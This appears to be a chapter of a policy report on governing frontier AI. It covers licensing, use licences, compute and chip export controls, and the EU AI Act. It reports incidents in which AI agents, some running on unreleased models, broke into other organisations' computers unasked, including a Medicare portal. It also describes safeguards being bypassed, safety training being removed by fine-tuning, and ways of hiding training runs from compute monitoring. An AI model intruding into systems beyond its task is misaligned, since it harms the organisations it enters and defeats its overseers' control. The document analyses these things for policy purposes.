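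The Senate draft and Anthropic's would both override some state AI laws, so Congress could remove these duties without replacing them with a licence. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might slow the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the states may move faster.

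### The case for requiring permission

The argument for government licences starts from the claim that some models could do severe harm. In 2023 this was largely a forecast. By 2026 there was much stronger evidence for it in hacking, since models had broken into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents companies have disclosed killed large numbers of people or caused a billion dollars in damage. The claim that models could cause a catastrophe therefore still depends on how their abilities are expected to develop.

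Supporters of licensing must also show that punishing developers after the harm would be inadequate. For ordinary products, fines and lawsuits are often enough, because a company that expects to pay for injuries takes care to prevent them. They work badly when the company can't pay for the damage or can't withdraw the product. This is a good reason to check the most capable models before their developers publish the weights, but a weaker reason to license a closed model that its developer can quickly switch off.

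Checking models only at release may also be too late. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased internal model, so a licence requirement for releasing models would not have covered it. Supporters of licensing who worry about such cases would need to require a licence for developing models. That is much harder to design, because officials would have to judge a model before it existed or keep testing it throughout training.

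The argument also depends on officials being able to tell which models are dangerous. Government testers examined the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still got around some of them. Testers can prove that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something harmful, but if they fail, they learn only that they didn't find a way in the time they had. Drug regulators face a similar problem with rare side effects, but patients don't try to make an approved medicine more harmful, as some users do with models.

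Licensing would still catch models whose dangers are obvious in testing, if the regulator has skilled staff and enough time. Whether that justifies the burden of licensing depends partly on how much mandatory disclosure and audits could achieve alone. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers. Audits would embarrass a careless company and warn its customers, but they wouldn't stop a company that read an alarming report and released the model anyway because a rival was about to do the same. Stopping that company would require a regulator with the power to refuse a release and to enforce the refusal.

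### Foreign developers, published weights and incumbents

A state can require foreign developers to get a licence before they sell to its residents, but it can't easily require one before they train or publish a model. If the United States refused a licence to an American company, Moonshot or Z.ai would remain free to release a similar model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models. Unless other developers' home states also refuse licences, a refusal delays the release of a similar model by only about half a year, which is how far open models trail the best closed ones.

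That delay helps with hacking, but it is worth less for a danger that nobody can prepare for in six months.

Permission matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Yet the American programme exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption does little harm while open models are less capable than closed ones. But if an American developer planned to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, the government would have no agreed opportunity to test it first. A developer could even publish a model's weights to avoid a review.

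Critics of licensing also expect large companies to benefit from it. If an application cost $5 million in staff time, testing and legal fees, it would take up half a percent of a $1 billion research budget but a quarter of a $20 million one. A large company can also afford to hire former regulators and send experts to the committees that write the tests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories have complained about the unpublished American rules.

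A high threshold answers much of this objection. Anthropic's policy framework, on which its draft bill builds, would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. A start-up below both figures would be exempt. Large companies could still influence the rules that apply to them, and a regulator that borrows experts and computing power from applicants may find it awkward to refuse them a license.

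Politicians can capture a licensing system too. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or delays one company's model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may output. Published criteria, written reasons for refusal and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger. The current American arrangement has no published criteria, so even a Congress opposed to licensing could improve it by requiring the government to publish its rules.

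Despite these objections, there is still a narrow case for licensing the strongest models. A home state could license a few large developers for specific dangers, especially before they publish weights, while accepting that this would mainly delay those dangers. A general licence for AI models would cost much more and protect little, because most models pose no such danger and most states have no frontier developers to license.

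### What a use licence forbids

Developers who publish weights can't check each user, so some put restrictions in the licence. The best-known licences of this kind are Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience published BLOOM under one in 2022, and the first version of Stable Diffusion used another. These licences let people use, change and sell the model but forbid certain uses. For both models, these include breaking the law, exploiting children, using false information to harm others and providing medical advice. McDuff and colleagues estimated in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) that about 40,000 model and software repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

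Companies also write their own licences. Meta's Llama licence incorporates a list of forbidden uses and adds terms that protect Meta's business. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. For the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, Meta's policy gives no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, although they may use products that others build with the models. A private contract can therefore exclude developers across the EU without a government decision.

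A RAIL licence requires anyone who shares the model, or a derivative such as a fine-tuned version, to include its restrictions in their own terms and give notice of them. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM and sells the result to a bank, it should pass the restrictions on to the bank, which should do the same if it shares the model. This works only if each party copies the terms.

Many developers who build on a model drop the restrictions in its licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project incorporated a model, restrictive clauses disappeared because the project's developers had released their work on permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a similar drift among fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, often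 in breach of the original terms. Both studies compare licences and can't detect whether people use the models in forbidden ways, which may happen whether or not the restrictions are kept.

### Use licences in court

Courts enforce free software licences. Robert Jacobsen, who wrote free software for controlling model railways, sued a company that had copied his files without the credits his licence required. In 2008 an American appeals court held that breaking the licence in this way could be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. This matters because a copyright owner can sue people who never accepted the licence, and can often get a court to stop the copying.

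A ban on harmful uses is harder to enforce through copyright than a limit on copying. In 2010 an American appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used automated programs against the rules had broken their contract with the game's maker but had not infringed its copyright, because the rule concerned how they played and not whether they copied the game. A rule against giving medical advice with a model looks much the same. The developer would probably have to sue for breach of contract. That requires showing that the user accepted the terms, and the developer would struggle to prove that it had lost money on a model it gave away.

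It's also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright law protects only what human authors create, and a training program sets the weights' values. There seems to be no reported judgment enforcing a model's use restrictions against someone further down the supply chain, so these cases are the best available guide.

Meta ran into the practical limits of its use restrictions in 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its policy forbade this, but it had no way to withdraw the model. Within days it changed the policy to let American defence agencies use Llama. Such restrictions work better against companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They also work better through model hubs, which can remove a model for breaching its licence, as Hugging Face did with a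 model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice.

### Both licences in the invented case

Suppose country A, where the developer is based, requires a government licence for frontier models. The model that gave the wrong doses probably wouldn't need one, because a small firm's fine-tuned leaflet service can run on a model well below the frontier. Even if it needed one, A's officials would be testing for hacking and biological weapons, and would have little reason to check whether it gives the correct dose of a children's painkiller in D's language.

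D would do better to license the service. Before the service opened to the public, D's medicines regulator could make the firm submit its answers to 500 questions from parents, checked by pharmacists. If the service got 20 doses wrong, the regulator could refuse permission until the firm had fixed them, without needing to know whether the fault lay in the weights or the leaflets. It could also make the license conditional on repeating the test whenever the firm changed the model. Licensing would have delayed the firm by some months and perhaps prevented the illnesses. Parents could still ask a foreign chatbot that had never applied for a license, so D would want the test to be cheap enough that a safe local service could survive.

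Now suppose the developer published the model under a RAIL licence that bans its use for medical advice. The firm broke the licence as soon as it opened for business. The developer could sue the firm and end its right to use the model, but it doesn't know the firm exists, and a lawsuit would draw attention to the model's mistakes. The parents can't sue under the licence because they aren't parties to it, though their lawyer could use the clause as evidence that the firm ignored a warning. If the firm had downloaded a derivative whose maker dropped the ban, it might never have seen the warning.

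D could make it an offence to run a service that breaks the model's licence. Its regulator would then have a ready-made list of forbidden uses to enforce, but a foreign developer would have written the list and could change it at short notice. D would be safer writing its own rule on medical advice and letting the firm choose any model that meets it.

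## Regulation through computing power

A government can license frontier models only if it knows who is training them. Developers may not volunteer this, and a training program looks much like any other software until it runs on thousands of chips. Many proposals therefore start with the chips and the companies that rent them out.

### Why regulators look at chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or finished models. Large training runs are detectable because the buildings that house them use a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to ship a chip and the customer cannot copy somebody else's. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform. By contrast, nobody can withhold or count the copies of a published model.

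Computing power is also easier to regulate because few companies make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could produce chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, so a rule that binds those factories affects nearly every new AI chip. China is spending heavily to make its own chips, which may weaken this advantage.

### What compute providers can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using compute providers as regulatory intermediaries. Governments already use airlines this way, requiring them to identify passengers, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Compute providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

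A provider secures a model by protecting the weights and training data on its machines from theft. Many providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but probably not experts with money and patience. A provider can also keep records of who used how much compute, so that investigators can later trace who trained a model that caused harm. It can verify that customers are who they claim to be, or that they are running the kind of job they declared. It can enforce rules by refusing a customer or stopping a job, for example when a developer cannot show that it told the government about a large training run.

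Providers already collect much of the information they would need in order to bill customers and maintain the machines. They know which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected, and they can measure power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can use this information, without reading the customer's files, to infer whether the customer is training a large model or running one for users, and to estimate how much compute the job has used.

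*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on records from a supercomputing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their jobs. Providers cannot tell what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing" could one day let a chip certify these facts without revealing the code or data, but it is not ready for training runs that use thousands of chips.

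Some of the largest developers, such as Google, own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that Google could not avoid them by calling its use internal. But Google would then be checking itself, so the government would still need its own inspectors.

### A training threshold, worked through

Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure the EU uses to decide which models get extra scrutiny. A developer rents 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 35% of their maximum. The calculation is:

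- 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- 10²⁵ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸) = 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days
- 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁸) = 29 million seconds, or about 331 days

The provider knows that the developer used 10,000 chips for 33 days, but it may not know that they ran at 35% of full speed. If it assumes full speed, it will estimate 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the true figure, and the developer would appear to cross the threshold after 12 days. A workable law therefore has to specify how to count FLOP.

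The developer could also split the run among four providers, renting 2,500 chips from each and linking them over the internet. Each provider would then record only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Slow connections would waste some of the work, and if they wasted a fifth, the run would take 41 days. The developer would still have a legal duty to report the total, but if it didn't, no single provider's records would show the violation. Some bank customers similarly divide a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Regulators could respond by requiring providers to pool their records for large customers.

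A better training method can bring a model below the threshold without any concealment. Suppose next year a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, which is about the current rate of improvement. The run would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 11 days, and the developer would not have to report it, although the model would be just as dangerous. At that rate, a model that once required 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ after a little over two years. The government could lower the threshold each year, but the law would then cover more and more harmless models.

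### American controls on chip exports

The most important compute rules in force are American export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, unrelated to the Bank for International Settlements). The bureau restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. The bureau restated this requirement in May 2026, after its refusal to enforce a broader Biden-era rule had left exporters unsure, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

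The government has become less strict about sales to China itself. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and similar products. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out a case-by-case review instead. A seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers, and the H200 is subject to a 25% tariff when it passes through the United States.

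In November a House of Representatives committee reported that the bureau had approved 21 licences covering 879,868 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

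The Chinese government then held up many of the chips that Washington had allowed. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, and an American licence does not oblige it to accept imports. A large buyer with its own chip industry therefore has leverage that a small country lacks.

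### Renting chips in third countries

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

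A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing capacity to a Chinese-owned company or to one from Macau or the other embargoed countries. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds in the worked example, 750 chips would take about 441 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

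The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Singapore that bought its machines for local customers now needs American permission before it takes on a large Chinese one. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule reaches unusually far, since the operator, the building and the customer may all be outside the United States.

The bureau also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for buyers with headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo therefore needs American permission for its chips, while an American competitor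 in the same city might not. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences, except for some approved companies.

### Legal objections

Companies that want to challenge the new rule have two main arguments, the first of which is about the bureau's authority. That authority was already in doubt when the government restricted Fable 5, because the bureau had advised that remote use is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. This will make it harder for the bureau to argue that it had the power all along, though it can reply that it is regulating the use of American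 chips and not the rental service itself.

The second argument is about fairness. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited exporting chips to a third country in order to rent them to Chinese companies. Many companies had understood the rule differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bureau told data centres acting in good faith that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". That statement would help a company accused of breaking the older rule, but it is less useful against the new one, which at least gives existing operators 90 days.

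China has promised countermeasures without saying what they will be, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Who checks the customers?

The United States came close to requiring much of what Heim and colleagues propose. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The order also required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

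Customer checks returned in November 2026 as part of the export controls. An exporter must now obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. These checks serve a narrower purpose than the ones Biden ordered. They help identify Chinese-owned customers, but no provider has to tell the government that a French or American company is training a dangerous model. The US government therefore uses private companies to keep chips from its rivals, and relies mostly on developers for information about safety.

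Customers may object to either kind of check. A provider's records could reveal when a developer will finish its next model, which its competitors would like to know. Heim and colleagues reply that few companies rent enough compute to attract scrutiny, and that reporting on companies raises fewer problems because data protection law mainly protects people. That is a good answer for large training runs, but it is less convincing for monitoring what people ask a model, since their questions may concern their health or work.

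Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because an American provider would report to the American government. A German ministry may not want that government to know how much compute it uses and when. Heim and colleagues accept that this could make American providers less attractive abroad. They recommend common international rules but don't work out how governments would agree on them.

### Smuggling and checks inside the chip

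Chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department has not put it on its trade blacklist. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation. A licence system can do little about buyers who lie convincingly, and the department can't keep inspectors at every warehouse.

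The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for export-controlled chips. A trusted server would send the chip a coded request and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. If a chip had been moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, a server in Singapore could not get a reply in less than about 17 milliseconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

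The paper examines 20 mechanisms for regulating AI through computing power and rates how close each is to use. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, power measurements, physical inspections and export controls. Software location checks, customer identification and a register of chips need engineering work but no basic research. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way, or stop working when a licence expires, need several years of development. The paper rates a system requiring several governments to approve each training run as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype.

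The tools that treaty inspectors would need most are the furthest from ready. The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough computers contained them. A programme started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips without the controls would remain in use.

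These controls would not have to be unbreakable. A company might pay a fee if tampering to avoid it cost more, and existing security features can block many simple attacks. A government with a good laboratory could open up and alter a few chips, but probably not thousands. The paper recommends designs in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, an approach that international nuclear inspections also try to use.

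The off-switch raises a harder political problem because whoever renews the licences could disable computers in another country's hospitals or ministries. Today, the United States or an American company would probably hold that power. Governments that worry about Microsoft suspending an email account have much more reason to refuse chips with an off-switch. Sharing control among several governments would help, but no one has designed a system for handling disagreements between them.

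### Hiding a large training run

A developer determined to avoid regulation might spread its chips over many sites, each too small to require registration, instead of using a large data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines this strategy. In newer training methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed updates with the others, so the sites can use ordinary internet connections.

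Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours strict limits on AI development, built a simulator to estimate the cost. He concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold in this way. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars for 10²⁵ FLOP and billions for 10²⁶. In the simulation, a hidden run that reached 10²⁶ FLOP produced a model about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute.

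There is much less evidence at the upper end. The largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/200 of 10²⁶, and Rahman takes several of his efficiency figures from even smaller experiments. He regards the general finding as robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ as very uncertain. He also assumes that the developer can find enough good training data. Few companies would accept such costs today, while American law lets them train openly, but a strict licensing system would give them a reason to.

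Rahman still recommends regulating compute, through a register of chips with location checks, short-notice inspections, and rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could help because running hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom could report the operation. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend that idea to unauthorised training. He also wants regulators to consider both a cluster's memory and its speed when deciding whether its owner must register it, and to investigate large unexplained purchases of hardware.

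He rejects limits on internet speed, which would punish everyone else, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would reveal little because most of it is encrypted. The measures he recommends work better against companies than against governments. An employee of a secret state laboratory is unlikely to claim a reward from the country the laboratory is hiding from, and inspectors could not enter without the state's consent.

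### Small training runs and heavy use

A developer may not need to hide anything if it can shift computation from training to use. Many recent models answer better when they work through a problem at length, or when they produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶ by using much more compute for each answer. In the worked example, 10²⁴ FLOP takes little more than three days. The extra compute would go into answering users, so a training threshold would never count it.

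Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out the compute used after training. He argues that thresholds are still useful as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. This seems right, particularly if officials also test some models below the threshold.

Compute providers could regulate use as well as training. Running a model for millions of people takes many chips, so a provider could notice a large deployment even if the training went unnoticed. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 tools he examines for regulating use rely on technology already in commercial use, such as request logs. They work much less well against people who run a small model on their own computers, and none is adequate against a government that wants to evade them.

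Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a more general reason to expect small training budgets to become important. They compare a leading developer, which increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so even the fixed budget buys about four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last, they calculate that the gap between the two models grows for about three years from the time when $1,000 could train a leading model, and then shrinks.

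The calculation measures how well models predict text, not how well they can break into a computer. It also may not hold for models that learn from trial and error or from data that other models generate, as many now do. The evidence on actual training is inconclusive, and by one rough measure the gap was steady or growing. But if the result holds even in part, a fixed threshold mainly gives regulators more time. A capability that only a few companies can afford to train this year may be affordable to many more in a few years, when there may be too many developers to inspect.

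### Who could have acted in the invented case?

The developer from country A rented machines in B from a provider based in C. Suppose its model used as much training compute as the larger Apertus model, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover it. If B or C had a lower threshold, the provider would have reported the run, and officials would have learned the developer's name and how many chips it used, but not that the model gets children's doses wrong. The size of a training run does not reveal this kind of fault.

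The small firm in D would be even harder to notice. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and the firm might have done it in a few days on a handful of rented chips. D could require data centres on its territory to identify anyone who rents machines for a medical service, and order them to disconnect any such service that gives dangerous advice. This would help against a service that hid its owners while running in D, but it would add little against the firm in the case, because D's regulator can already close that firm.

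Now suppose the model was still being trained and was dangerous because it was exceptionally good at hacking. C's government could order the provider to stop the training job, which would take minutes. B's government could send inspectors or cut the power to the building. If the machines contained Nvidia chips, the United States could threaten to withhold replacements from the provider, although neither company is American. D's government could ask the other three governments for help.

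A state that hosts data centres has some leverage even if it makes no chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But if Malaysia demanded too much, customers could rent elsewhere. Its own companies have also needed American licences since November to buy more advanced chips. The United States has less reason to worry about customers leaving, because most other suppliers of frontier compute also depend on American chips.

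D could gain a little influence by buying compute jointly with its neighbours, or by signing an agreement with C that gives D's regulator access to provider records after a serious accident. C might agree, since it would lose little and its own citizens could benefit from similar access abroad. D would still depend on C having required providers to keep those records.

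## Rules on release and use

A state with no chip makers, cloud companies or frontier AI developers can still decide what companies may sell on its territory and what people there may do with it. Most countries import their cars and medicines and regulate both in this way. A foreign manufacturer can escape such rules by staying out of the market, so the rules work best on companies that want to sell there and on products that reach customers through somebody the state can fine.

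The European Union has gone furthest with this approach to AI. Its AI Act of 2024 resembles older EU laws on machinery and toys, with duties that depend on what a product is for. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked up with the July 2026 changes, defines providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. People who use one privately have no duties as deployers.

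The Act treats a model as a component and a system as the finished product. If a company builds a translation app on Moonshot's Kimi, Moonshot is the provider of the model and the company is the provider of the app. A hospital that uses the app is a deployer.

Somebody who changes a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens if the extra training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training version 1.5 of the larger Apertus model took about 13% of the compute used for version 1.0. If an outside company had done that work, it would not have become the provider of a new model, though it would have had duties for any system it built.

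The one-third rule spares the many people who fine-tune models on small budgets. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Qi and colleagues removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which took far less than a third of the original compute.

### Larger models, open models and the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give useful information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers these duties are meant to address, such as chemical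 and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, for example because thousands of businesses use it. The larger Apertus model is just below the threshold.

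Developers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation, because much of the information is already public. According to Hacker and colleagues, they qualify for this exemption only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let everyone use, change and share the model freely. Many models described as open source fail this test, including Llama, because its licence restricts very large companies. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

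The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so above the threshold an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. For the open-weight developer, testing the model before publication is the most useful of these duties. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in other ways. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, to let outside experts test their models, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach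 involving a model within five days of learning about it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no large Chinese developer. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

### What the Commission has done so far

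On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

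The Act does not require permission before release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not market it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. But the company still decides whether to release it, and the Commission can intervene only afterwards. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers if the talks fail.

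In late August the Commission sent its first formal questions. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined the talks. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the Commission also questioned Chinese companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the officials very cooperative before August, but that they now expect companies to have their documents ready.

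The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or restriction on a model.

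Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The developers can argue that their agents were in a laboratory test. The Commission can reply that a test that ends on another company's servers meets that exception, but the Act uses "real-world conditions" for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The Commission has a better case where the agents ran on a model that was already on the market.

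If the developers are right, the EU has little control over the period before release, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. It could still use ordinary hacking laws, but those apply only after a break-in.

### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's ability to shape world markets the "Brussels Effect". A company that depends on European customers adapts its whole business to European rules, and people elsewhere benefit. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, many companies rebuilt the systems that handle personal data and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

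Christoph doubts that this will happen with AI, because developers can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. But Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph makes an exception for the strongest models, if the EU decides early enough on safety measures that require changing the model itself. Iradukunda thinks the code of practice already contains such measures.

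Each argument fits some of the code's measures. A developer keeps one set of weights, so protecting them from theft helps customers everywhere. If testing reveals a danger and the developer retrains the model, everyone gets the safer version. But a filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 is separate software, so a developer could switch it off for customers outside Europe. Incident reports sent to the European Commission don't help a regulator in Nairobi unless the Commission shares them.

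It is also hard to tell what the code has changed, because several large developers had safety policies before it existed and California now requires similar ones. The best evidence for Iradukunda's view would be a developer that retrained a model for all its customers because of a European demand, but no such case seems to be public.

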